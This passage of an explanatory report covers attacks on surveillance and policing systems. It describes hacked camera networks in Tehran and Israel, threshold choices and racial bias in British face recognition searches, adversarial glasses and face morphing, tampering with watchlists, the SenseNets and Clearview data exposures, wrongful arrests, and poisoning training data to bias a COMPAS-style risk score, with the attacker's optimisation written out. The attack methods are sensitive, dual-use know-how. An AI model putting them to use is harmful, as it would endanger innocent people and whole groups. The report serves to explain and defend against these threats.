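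DOJ OIG recommended that the FBI include every known weakness in its plan, finish a long-term strategy, settle who is in charge when an incident occurs, and train more people in advanced techniques. In its reply of March 18, 2025, the FBI neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations but promised to act on them. By then, it had either matched each item in *Anatomy of a Case* to a remedy or accepted the risk. The auditors were satisfied with that list, though the plan was still a draft. The FBI said its deputy director was in charge of responding to incidents. It had asked for money for more courses in two successive budgets, without success.

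American police forces also have informants to protect. In November 2025 MS-ISAC, a cybersecurity organization for state and local governments, published *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance*, which opens with the FBI audit and examines the same problem in police computer systems, radios and phones.

### Why Tehran had so many cameras

Iran's government has put up tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest, according to the Associated Press report *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026). In the subway, face recognition identifies women who are not wearing the compulsory headscarf. The authorities added cameras to watch the crowds during the protests of December 2025. The next month they crushed nationwide demonstrations, killing many thousands of people.

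By then outsiders had broken into Iranian camera systems several times. In 2021 an exile group leaked footage of abuse inside Tehran's Evin prison. In 2022 another group said it had hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran, and it posted gigabytes of video and internal data on Telegram. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel used Tehran's cameras to locate and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary. The strike injured President Masoud Pezeshkian.

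That September, Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said publicly, "All the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel." He may have exaggerated, but his government had little reason to want this reported.

Sanctions made the network harder to secure. Kang and Mednick write that Iran has trouble buying current hardware and software and often relies on Chinese electronics, older systems and pirated copies of Windows. The government still kept adding cameras. A regional official told the Financial Times that Israel had also hacked the cameras installed for the December protests and was watching their footage in real time.

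### From footage to a target

On February 28, 2026, an Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, while he was meeting senior officials at his compound near Pasteur Street in Tehran. The Financial Times published the most detailed account of how Israel found him, and The Irish Times also ran it as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending encrypted images to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel.

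Much of this surveillance targeted bodyguards and drivers, since a supreme leader seldom appears on traffic cameras but his guards drive to work. One camera showed where they liked to park their own cars. Algorithms then added details to a file on each guard, including his address, hours, route to work and, most usefully, which official he usually protected. Intelligence officers call the result a "pattern of life".

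With such files, analysts can infer officials' movements from those of their guards. For example, if the guards of three ministers all park near the compound on a morning when they would normally be off duty, the ministers are probably meeting there, even if no camera has filmed the ministers themselves. Israeli analysts also used social network analysis, a mathematical method that maps the connections among people, to find people who were more important than their titles suggested.

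Until recently, the amount of video would have made this very slow. Older software could run only a few dozen preset searches, such as for a particular make of car. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), another Financial Times report, describes newer tools that accept searches in ordinary language. An analyst can ask for two men passing a bag, or for a vehicle that has driven past the same place several times in a short period. A co-founder of the company Airis said AI had cut this sort of work "from days to minutes" within a year. His company sells such a system, but officials who use or fear the technology described a similar change.

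Iran's attacks on Israeli cameras show that even break-ins requiring little skill can be useful in war. Walla's *מאות מצלמות נפרצו בישראל* (2026) reports that attackers broke into more than 250 security cameras in Israel within a year and that one, in a chicken coop in the north, revealed troop movements. The security association ASIS International writes that the attackers used known flaws, some of which camera owners could have patched since 2017. According to the head of Israel's cyber agency, Iran took over a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute of Science just before striking the building in June 2025. Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, concluded that Iran uses hacked cameras to support its missile operations and assess the damage.

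A person can watch one camera pointed at a known building, but finding a particular man in footage from thousands of cameras takes software that can search all of it. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Iran lacked this ability, which limited the value of its hacks.

### How much the cameras contributed

Most of the people who described the Tehran operation would not give their names. Kang and Mednick relied on an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. Their account closely resembles the earlier one in the Financial Times, including the detail about the camera that showed the parked cars, and the two news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people. In NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), a senior Israeli defense official also credited the traffic cameras, but NPR said it had not confirmed the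 Financial Times' account of how Israel analyzed the data. Israeli officials could have reasons to overstate the cameras' role, since doing so would frighten Iran's surviving leaders and draw attention away from informers.

Two officials have spoken on the record. Alexander Bortnikov, director of Russia's FSB security service, said in May 2026 that the attackers had located Iranian officials "in part, through software 'backdoors' in Tehran's video surveillance systems". He was warning his regional chiefs and may have been repeating press reports. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, who had been at the compound minutes before the strike, admitted in July that the intelligence breach behind the killing was still open, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הייתי שם* (2026). That breach could equally be hacked cameras or a spy.

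The Financial Times' sources described the cameras as one of hundreds of streams of intelligence used to find Khamenei. Hacked cameras and phone networks indicated that the meeting was going ahead, but the CIA had "something even more concrete": a human source. Senior Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a classified AI platform combined data from street cameras, payment systems and internet control points, and that Israel had recruited insiders in the Iranian government. Amit Assa, a former officer of Israel's domestic security service, told the Associated Press that cameras matter most for confirmation, because a commander who sees the target's face finds it easier to order a strike.

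Earlier leaks and an Iranian politician's complaint, as well as anonymous briefings, are strong evidence that Israel had access to Tehran's cameras, but the evidence that the strike depended on them is much weaker. Khamenei was not in either of the two bunkers where Israel's bombs could not have reached him.

In both cities the attackers used the cameras to watch people. Nobody has reported that the cartel's hacker or Israel changed any footage or made the authorities' own face recognition give wrong results. An engineer checking the recordings for tampering would have found none, because the pictures were genuine. During the strike, Israel also disrupted parts of about a dozen mobile phone towers near Pasteur Street so that the guards' phones seemed busy to anyone calling with a warning.

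### Cameras that send out faces and plates

Israel had the software to analyze raw video, but a less capable attacker may not need it, because many newer cameras do the analysis themselves. Matt Brown, the researcher who found plate readers streaming openly on the internet, told Scientific American that cameras used to send their video to a data center for processing, but specialized chips now let them do this work themselves (edge computing). These cameras send out their findings along with the pictures.

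Camera software records a license plate as text and can record a face as a set of numbers to compare with those of other faces. Computers can use these numbers to identify people even when the accompanying picture is too grainy for a human viewer. If Iran's cameras produce such data to catch women without headscarves, anyone who breaks into the stream could use it to look for a minister or a bodyguard, provided they have compatible software and a photograph of the person.

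Analyzed data is also much easier to steal than video. Suppose a camera sends two megabits of video a second, or about 22 gigabytes a day. If 10,000 cars pass and the camera describes each in 100 characters, the day's list takes one megabyte. An administrator might notice thousands of cameras sending video abroad, but a few thousand short lists could pass for routine network traffic.

Someone with a stolen control-room login can run increasingly powerful searches. A European official told the Financial Times that his country uses language-based video search in its cities. Chinese procurement records show purchases of cameras and software that can find footage from a written description.

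So far this risk is mostly a prediction. Brown was describing what an intruder could obtain, and no one has reported that Israel took face data from Iranian cameras. On-camera analysis can improve security if the camera sends out only rare alerts and deletes everything else, but police usually keep the data so they can search it later.

### Why closed networks fail once someone is inside

Paul Marrapese, a security engineer, told the Associated Press that a scan in 2026 had found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds around the world, almost 2,000 of them in Iran. But governments usually put their cameras on a private network that outsiders can't reach from the internet. Brown suspects that Israel had to get into such a network in Tehran.

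The hard part for an intruder is getting into the network. On many closed networks the cameras, like the plate readers Brown found, don't require a password, so the whole system depends on keeping intruders out. Someone who gets in at one point can move from camera to camera. Each camera is also a small computer on a public street, connected to the rest of the network, so there are many places where an intruder could try to get in.

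An intelligence service can get into a camera network in several ways. It can buy the same camera models and have researchers look for flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about. It can tamper with equipment before delivery. It can also recruit someone who already has access, which works even against a network with no internet connection. Marrapese described humans as "kind of the weakest link."

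The usual remedy is to stop trusting users and devices just because they are inside the network. C5 says it divides its network into isolated segments so that data can't flow freely between systems, and gives each user only certain rights. An intruder in one segment then sees only one part of the city. This is harder in an old network, because most cities have bought their cameras over many years, and some older models may no longer receive updates.

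### The danger to those who build the network

Conor Healy, research director of the surveillance publication IPVM, sees an irony in Khamenei's death. He told the Associated Press that authoritarian governments build camera networks to secure their rule, but the same networks may expose their leaders to assassins. A security official from a country in Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking states, said of China, "They're the ones putting the cameras up," and added that his side only had to find a way in.

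Other governments seem to take the danger seriously. After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services shut down parts of a special camera system that protects President Vladimir Putin, according to two people familiar with the matter. They turned those parts back on only after engineers had tried to disconnect the system completely from the internet, though disconnecting it would not stop an insider. The system is separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch ordinary Muscovites. A Ukrainian hacker told the Financial Times that cameras around the Kremlin are still "regularly hacked".

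Cameras have exposed Iran's security forces as well as its leaders. The cameras installed to watch protesters in December 2025 also filmed the Basij, the paramilitary force the government uses against them, and Israel used the footage to identify some Basij members. When the Basij set up wartime checkpoints in March, many members had stopped wearing their distinctive camouflage jackets. Israel still identified them, according to a person familiar with the operation, by combining footage from traffic cameras, dashboard cameras and drones with car registrations.

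A target who knows about the danger can often reduce it. Uren (2026) points out in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* that these feeds are most useful before a war, while people still keep to their routines. Once bombs fall, officials move to bunkers and those routines end. Israel searched for Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, for more than a year, using tools that included software that tries to identify people by how they walk. Soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone filmed his last moments without recognizing him, because he was wearing goggles and had wrapped a scarf around his ears.

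Informants and ordinary residents have fewer ways to protect themselves. The witnesses whom the cartel reportedly killed had no part in building Mexico City's camera network and probably did not know that anyone was watching the attaché. In Tehran, hackers posted footage on Telegram in 2022, where anyone could look through it for a particular person.

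## Face recognition: altered images, changed settings and stolen databases

Police often use face recognition software to identify a stranger in footage. The software compares the person's face with a database of stored faces and suggests names. An attacker can mislead it by altering the footage, the database or the threshold for a match, and someone who copies the database learns whom the system can identify. False matches also happen without an attacker, and several have led police to jail innocent people.

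### From a photograph to a suspect

British police search for faces in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. An officer submits a still image, perhaps from a shop camera, a doorbell or social media. The software finds the face and converts it into a *template*, a list of numbers that it can compare with others. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates even if the lighting differs.

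The software compares the new template with those of the stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. Scores in the British system run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 means only that the software rated the pair as more alike than a pair that scores 0.7, not that there is an 80 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person. Another company's software might give the same pair a quite different score.

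Two settings determine what the officer sees: the maximum length of the list and the threshold, which is the score a stored face must exceed to appear on it. The software ranks the remaining candidates by score. A trained operator compares the pictures by eye and passes a likely match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

Face recognition software ranks the faces in a gallery by their similarity to the person in the picture, but this does not show whether that person is in the gallery. Without a minimum similarity score, a search for someone who is not there still returns a full list of wrong candidates.

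Live face recognition makes the same comparison for everyone who walks past a camera, usually against a much smaller watchlist, and alerts officers on the spot. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the British parliament's science office.

### How many innocent people a search returns

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates for the Cognitec software behind the British database. The laboratory tested it with photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. In 3,914 searches, it left the volunteer's own picture out of the gallery, so any candidate the software returned was a false match.

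With the threshold at 0.80, 2.7 percent of these searches returned at least one innocent person. At 0.85, only 0.2 percent did. But the national database is about 105 times as large as the test gallery, and every added photograph is another chance to find a lookalike. If false matches grow in proportion, the expected number of innocent candidates per search is at least:

- 0.027 × 105, or about 2.8, at a threshold of 0.80
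- 0.002 × 105, or about 0.2, at a threshold of 0.85

In 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, police would therefore receive about 28,000 innocent candidates at the lower setting and 2,000 at the higher one. The estimate is rough, partly because the test gallery held equal numbers of white, Asian and Black people and of men and women, while the real one probably contains far more white men, for whom the software makes fewer false matches. Some people also appear in the database several times. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while many stills from street cameras are not, and image quality can shift the scores.

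A higher threshold also loses some correct matches. When the volunteer's picture was in the gallery, the software found it 99.0 percent of the time at 0.80 and 97.4 percent of the time at 0.85. For every 1,000 such searches, the higher threshold would miss 16 more correct matches.

### One number, different effects by race

The threshold affects some groups much more than others. The false-candidate columns below show the percentage of searches that returned at least one innocent person, by the group of the person in the submitted picture.

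| Threshold | Correct person found (%) | False candidate, all (%) | White (%) | Asian (%) | Black (%) | Black women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a setting of 0.80, a picture of a Black woman who was not in the gallery produced a false candidate about one time in ten, compared with about one in 2,500 for white people. The ratio is uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women and the white rate is so low that one more false match would change it a lot. But the National Physical Laboratory found that the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance.

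A false match endangers someone in the gallery who resembles the person in the submitted picture, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory estimated who would top the list of false candidates if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. White men make up 69 percent of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 29 percent of the top false candidates. Asian men would be 27 percent, compared with 7 percent of the arrests, and Black women would be 9 percent, compared with 1 percent. The balanced test gallery probably exaggerates these differences, because the real database contains more white men to match.

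Results also differ by race at a very high threshold. At 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers in the gallery, 91 percent of the white volunteers and 87 percent of the Black volunteers. Police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, so a missed match can hurt someone too.

### The dispute over the setting

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent.

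That fall doesn't show how many good leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, a stricter threshold removed far more false candidates than correct ones. But blurred or badly lit pictures may give even a correct match a low score, so in real cases the higher setting could also have removed many correct candidates. The police would have had to check a sample of the lost candidates to estimate how many were correct. The council's documents, as Wilding and Boffey describe them, record only the drop in possible matches and the complaints. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told the reporters that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

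The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold is now in use. But the Home Office wrote that at the setting police use, the software finds the person in more than 99 percent of searches for someone who is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, it reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the racial differences are large.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only a week before it commented in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. Some of the bias may have come from old software. Cognitec told Biometric Update that the police were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was available, and that upgrades had "significantly minimized bias" (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals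 Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

The Home Office bought a replacement from another company and said that police can run it at settings with no significant demographic differences. It planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* also reports no significant demographic differences for a live system at the two higher of the three thresholds tested. In November 2026 the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

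### The same change made by an intruder

An intruder, or an administrator with a grudge, could change the threshold without any police chief's approval. If someone lowered it from 0.85 to 0.75, then by the laboratory's figures the share of searches returning an innocent person would rise from 0.6 to 23.7 percent for pictures of Black people, and from zero to 2.4 percent for pictures of white people.

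In 2024, detectives noticed the higher threshold within weeks because they got fewer leads. A lower threshold would give them more leads, so they would have little reason to complain. A log of changes helps only if whoever alters the setting can't also edit the log. No public report describes an attacker changing a police threshold, and the change in Britain was a policy decision. But the British figures show that such an attacker could make a search system discriminate without any skill in machine learning.

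### Altering the face in front of the camera

Changing a setting requires access to the system, but anyone can change what a camera records. Researchers distinguish *dodging*, in which a person avoids recognition, from *impersonation*, in which the software mistakes them for a specific other person.

In the best-known experiments, from 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues used an ordinary printer to make patterned eyeglass frames meant to mislead face recognition software. They calculated the patterns from their knowledge of the models' inner workings. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, which kept the lighting steady. The software failed to recognize the wearers in at least 80 percent of the pictures. Impersonation was less reliable. The software took one man for the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 percent of pictures, but took another researcher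 for his target in only about 16 percent. The task was also easier than a police search because the models chose among at most 143 people.

Later work has tried to fool systems whose inner workings the attacker doesn't know. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes flat accessories as less effective against commercial systems and easier to detect with anti-spoofing software, which checks whether the camera is seeing a real, undisguised face. Three-dimensional designs have done better. The survey reports physical tests that got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems.

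Other researchers have used cheap equipment in place of printed glasses. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) tested a calculated pattern, shown on a smartphone screen, against commercial services and a real camera. The pattern was better than earlier methods at avoiding recognition. *Ghost Attack* (2026) adapted Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century theater trick that uses a reflection to make a figure appear. The attack combined a reflected image with the real face between the person and the camera. It fooled five open-source recognition models at a high rate and could also evade software that looks for disguises and blended photographs.

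Impersonating a chosen person remains harder than avoiding recognition. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) reports that 27 percent of targeted attempts succeeded on a standard set of celebrity photographs. That rate would give a burglar poor odds of framing a particular neighbor, but it might be enough for someone who can try repeatedly in front of a door camera.

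### From the laboratory to the street

Dodging is the attack most likely to work on the street, because the person only has to lower one match score. A hood, a surgical mask or a turned head may do that without any calculation. Optimized patterns matter more where people must show their faces, such as at a passport gate, but staff there can see someone wearing strange glasses or holding up a phone.

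Impersonation is harder because the pattern has to work at an angle and distance the attacker can't control, and the false match has to outscore millions of other stored faces. An operator then compares the pictures and may notice that they show different people. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that recent physical attacks often need special equipment or a design calculated for one person. Laboratory conditions can also differ greatly from those on a street. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), for instance, describes tests that photographed faces on a laptop screen instead of living people, partly so that other laboratories could repeat them easily.

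Even so, someone who only wants to avoid recognition can put an innocent person in danger. Suppose a thief has a custody photograph in the gallery, but a disguise pushes his score below the threshold, so the search leaves him out. It may return nothing, or only people who resemble the disguised face, and the detective has no way of knowing that the thief is missing from the results. One of those people could become a suspect in his place, though the thief didn't choose that person and may never find out.

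### One photograph, two people

An attacker who can submit a photograph for an official document has an easier task than one who must fool a street camera. *Face morphing* software blends two people's faces into one image that resembles both. NIST warns that face recognition can match such an image to either person, so that one of them can use the other's identity. In 2018 the German art collective Peng! obtained a real passport with a photograph that blended a member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief.

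Custody galleries are fairly safe from morphs because police take the photographs themselves. The danger is greater when police search passport or driver's license photographs, some of which applicants supply. If a smuggler shares a morphed passport with an accomplice, a search using footage of the smuggler could return the accomplice's name. A border officer checking the passport would also see a genuine document with a plausible likeness.

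At a 2026 workshop, Mei Ngan of NIST showed that leading face recognition developers had greatly reduced their systems' ordinary errors over seven years but had made them little, if any, less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. This makes some sense, because a morph contains features of both people.

Separate detection software works best on morphs made with familiar tools. In August 2025 NIST reported that the best detectors using a single photograph could catch up to 100 percent of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of genuine pictures. On morphs made with unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall well below 40 percent. Detectors that compare the picture with a second, trusted photograph of the person are more consistent. The best caught between 72 and 90 percent of morphs, and Ngan's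 2026 example still caught about 72 percent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

That false alarm rate would burden a passport office. If 100 of a million applications contained morphs, the detector in Ngan's example would catch about 72 of them and flag nearly 10,000 honest applicants. Ngan suggested running such detectors in the background first and investigating the flagged cases afterward. NIST considers prevention more effective, because applicants cannot submit a morph if officials take the photograph themselves. The institute has also begun testing whether software can recover the original faces from a morph, according to NIST's *FATE MORPH*.

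### Changing the gallery

An attacker who can edit the gallery doesn't need to fool a camera. The simplest change is to add a face. If someone puts a journalist's photograph on a live watchlist, officers may stop her each time she passes a police camera. As with a plate planted on a hot list, checking the match wouldn't reveal that the entry is false.

An insider who swaps the names attached to two custody photographs can send police to the wrong person's address. A search would still find the right face, and the operator would confirm the likeness, but the detective would then look for the wrong man. Seeing him in person might expose the mistake, but fingerprints from the original arrest would be better evidence, provided the insider hasn't altered them too.

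Deleting a guilty person's photograph protects them like a good disguise, but for every later search. It can also leave innocent people at the top of the list of possible matches. Regularly comparing the database with an offline backup would reveal all these changes, but someone has to distinguish tampering from the many legitimate additions and deletions.

Researchers have created "MasterFaces", which exploit the uneven spread of human faces to match unusually many people. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) examines their use against systems that check a user's identity, such as those that control entry to buildings. In principle, someone could also add one to a police gallery, where it could keep appearing as a candidate in unrelated cases. Nobody has reported finding a MasterFace in a police gallery, and no public case shows an outsider altering such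 a gallery.

Poor record keeping already exposes people to false matches from which the law should have protected them. A joint review found "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully kept custody images in the Police National Database, Computer Weekly reports, and a former biometrics commissioner estimated in 2023 that there were probably several million. These images can include people who were never convicted. A search can wrongly return any of the images, and a thief could steal them.

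### SenseNets and the people of Xinjiang

In February 2019 the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found that SenseNets, a Chinese face recognition company, had left a database online without a password. It held records on more than 2.5 million people, many of them in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The records included names, identity card numbers, home addresses, dates of birth, photographs and employers.

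The database also showed where people had been. Gevers counted about 6.7 million location records from one 24-hour period, with labels such as "mosque", "hotel" and "police station". Like the cameras used to find unveiled women in Tehran's subway, this system monitored people whom the state distrusted. With access to the database, an abusive relative or a foreign spy could have looked up a person's address and followed their movements.

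Gevers found signs that the database had been open since July 2018. After he warned the company, it blocked access from outside China, but it did not answer reporters' questions. Nobody has established how many other people copied the data in those months. Databases of this type normally let visitors change records as well as read them if no login is required. An intruder might therefore have been able to delete a person's record or add a false visit to a mosque, though no one reported that this happened.

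### Clearview AI and its customers

Clearview AI, an American company, built its gallery by copying billions of photographs from websites and social media. Police can submit a picture of almost anyone and receive links to where similar faces appear online. In February 2020 The Daily Beast obtained a notice in which the company told customers that an intruder had gained access to its customer list, the number of accounts each customer had opened and the number of searches each had run.

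Clearview said the intruder had not reached its servers or obtained the police's search histories. Its lawyer described data breaches as a part of modern life and said the company had fixed the flaw. If this account was accurate, the loss was much smaller than it could have been, since a suspect could have learned from the search histories that detectives had his picture.

A day after the Daily Beast story, BuzzFeed News reported that internal Clearview documents linked more than 2,200 organizations to the service, including private companies such as Walmart and Macy's, although Clearview had presented its product as a tool for law enforcement. BuzzFeed News didn't say that the documents came from the intruder.

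Two months later TechCrunch reported that Mossab Hussein, of the security company SpiderSilk, had found a Clearview code repository that required a password but let anyone register as a new user. It contained the source code for Clearview's software and keys to cloud storage, where Hussein found copies of its apps and about 70,000 videos from a camera in the lobby of an apartment building. Clearview said that no search histories or biometric identifiers had been exposed. Hussein reported the flaw and did not misuse what he found, but an attacker could use the source code to look for further weaknesses.

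Neither company is known to have lost a whole set of face templates. If one did, the people in the gallery could not change their faces the way its customers could change their passwords. A thief with the photographs can use any face recognition software to make new templates and search for the same people in other footage, including from hacked street cameras.

### Officers who trusted the match

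No attacker caused any of the publicly known wrongful arrests from face matches, but these arrests matter here because the same officers might trust a manufactured match just as much. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen such arrests in recent years. The true number is probably higher, since defendants often don't learn that the software played a part. British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake because of those searches.

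Police usually cite a trained person's check of every match as a safeguard, but this check is weaker than it sounds because the software has already searched millions of photographs and picked the ones most like the suspect. An innocent person on that list is there because of the resemblance, so confirming it adds little. Police need evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as where the person was at the time.

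The case of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, shows how a match can contaminate other evidence. In 2019 police ran a face recognition search on a poor-quality still of a man stealing watches from a shop. The search returned an old driver's license photograph of Williams, though according to his lawyers it was only the ninth candidate on the list. Detectives showed a lineup of six photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft and had only seen the video. She chose Williams. Her choice only appeared to be independent confirmation, because she was repeating the software's comparison between a blurred image and a lookalike.

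Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters and detained him for about 30 hours. When he held the surveillance picture beside his face, the detectives could see that it showed someone else, but he stayed in custody. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based only on a face match, or put a matched person in a lineup without other evidence linking them to the crime.

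Rules of this kind work only if detectives follow them. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. In his complaint, Osorio alleges that the department's policy already treated face matches as leads that could not establish identity, but that Detective Ryan Kilmer relied on the match alone and did not adequately verify Osorio's identity.

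In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the lawsuit go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from paying damages. Under the ruling, Kilmer can't defend the arrest by pointing to the software if he did what Osorio alleges, which the ruling does not establish.

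Other departments have made similar mistakes. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes officers in Florida who treated the candidates returned by a search as sufficient grounds for arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that most people known to have been wrongfully arrested are not white, but that growing use of the technology puts everyone at risk.

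Angela Lipps, a white grandmother from Tennessee, was among those detained longest. Officers arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting her neighbors' children, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. A false match had made her a suspect in a bank fraud investigation in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent nearly six months in jail, by the federation's account, before records cleared her. Investigators could have looked for such records before seeking her arrest. Fargo police now face a $10 million lawsuit over the false match and deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

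## Poisoning a risk score so that it discriminates

Someone who poisons the training data of a risk score can harm a whole group, whereas a false face match endangers one person at a time. Researchers have tested such poisoning attacks since 2020, often on records from one county in Florida.

### COMPAS and the Broward County records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared its scores for people in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts. No attacker is known to have been involved.

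ProPublica published the data, which soon became a standard test in fairness research. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) uses a version that covers 6,167 people. Each record includes race, gender and details such as the number of juvenile felonies and the degree of the current charge. It also shows whether police arrested the person for a new crime within two years.

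The experiments all attacked small models that researchers had built from the Broward records, not COMPAS itself. The researchers added false or carefully chosen records and retrained the models. A commercial product may use other data and have other safeguards. A new arrest is also an imperfect sign of a new crime.

### Measuring unfairness

A model satisfies *demographic parity* if it gives a favorable prediction, here "no new arrest", to the same share of each group. A related measure divides the disadvantaged group's share by the advantaged group's share. Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, this ratio should be at least 0.8.

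*Equalized odds* requires a model to have the same error rates in each group. Among people who were not arrested again, it should wrongly flag the same share of each group as likely reoffenders, and among people who were, it should miss the same share of each group. The *equalized odds gap* is the larger of the two differences in error rates between groups, so a gap of 0.2 means that one kind of error is 20 percentage points more common in one group.

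These requirements can conflict. Suppose police rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another. A perfect model would flag exactly those people, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. A similar conflict arose with COMPAS. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), its designers aimed for predictive parity, under which a high-risk rating is equally likely to be right in each group, and a later study found that it failed equalized odds. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that a score passes one fairness test even though it fails another.

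The research papers also use "positive" in opposite ways. Solans and colleagues use it for the favorable outcome, so their "false negatives" are people the model wrongly flagged. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a new arrest, so its false negatives are reoffenders the model missed.

### The attacker's calculation

An attacker who poisons training data does not choose the final model. The vendor's training program does that, by fitting a model to the genuine and false records together. The attacker has to predict what the program will do and pick the false record that causes the most harm afterward. In slightly simplified notation, Solans and colleagues write the problem like this:

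Choose x to maximize L(V, θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimizes F(T + (x, y), θ).

- x is the content of the false record, such as an age and a number of past arrests, and y is the outcome the attacker writes on it.
- T is the set of genuine training records, and T + (x, y) is the same set with the false record added.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, the weights it gives to each piece of information.
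- F is the training error, which the vendor's program makes as small as possible. The weights it arrives at are θ\*.
- V is a set of untouched records on which the attacker measures the harm, L.

Each value in x must stay within the range found in the real data, so the attacker can't invent a 400-year-old defendant. The harm function is:

L(V, θ) = (sum of ℓ over the disadvantaged group) + λ × (sum of ℓ over the advantaged group)

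Here ℓ is the model's error on one person, measured against a label the attacker made up. The attacker labels everyone in the disadvantaged group "no new arrest" and everyone in the advantaged group "new arrest". The error against these labels is largest when the model flags the disadvantaged group and clears the advantaged one, which is what the attacker wants. The factor λ is the size of the disadvantaged group divided by the size of the advantaged group, and it prevents the larger group from dominating the sum.

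To solve the problem, the attacker estimates how a small change to the false record would alter the retrained model, makes the change that increases L the most, and repeats this until L stops rising.

### Five false records among a thousand

In a simplified, invented example, a model flags anyone whose number of past arrests reaches a cutoff. For each of two neighborhoods, the training program compares cutoffs of 2 and 3 and picks the one that makes fewer errors. Neighborhood B has 200 people in the data:

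| Past arrests | People in B | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 40 | 18 | 22 |
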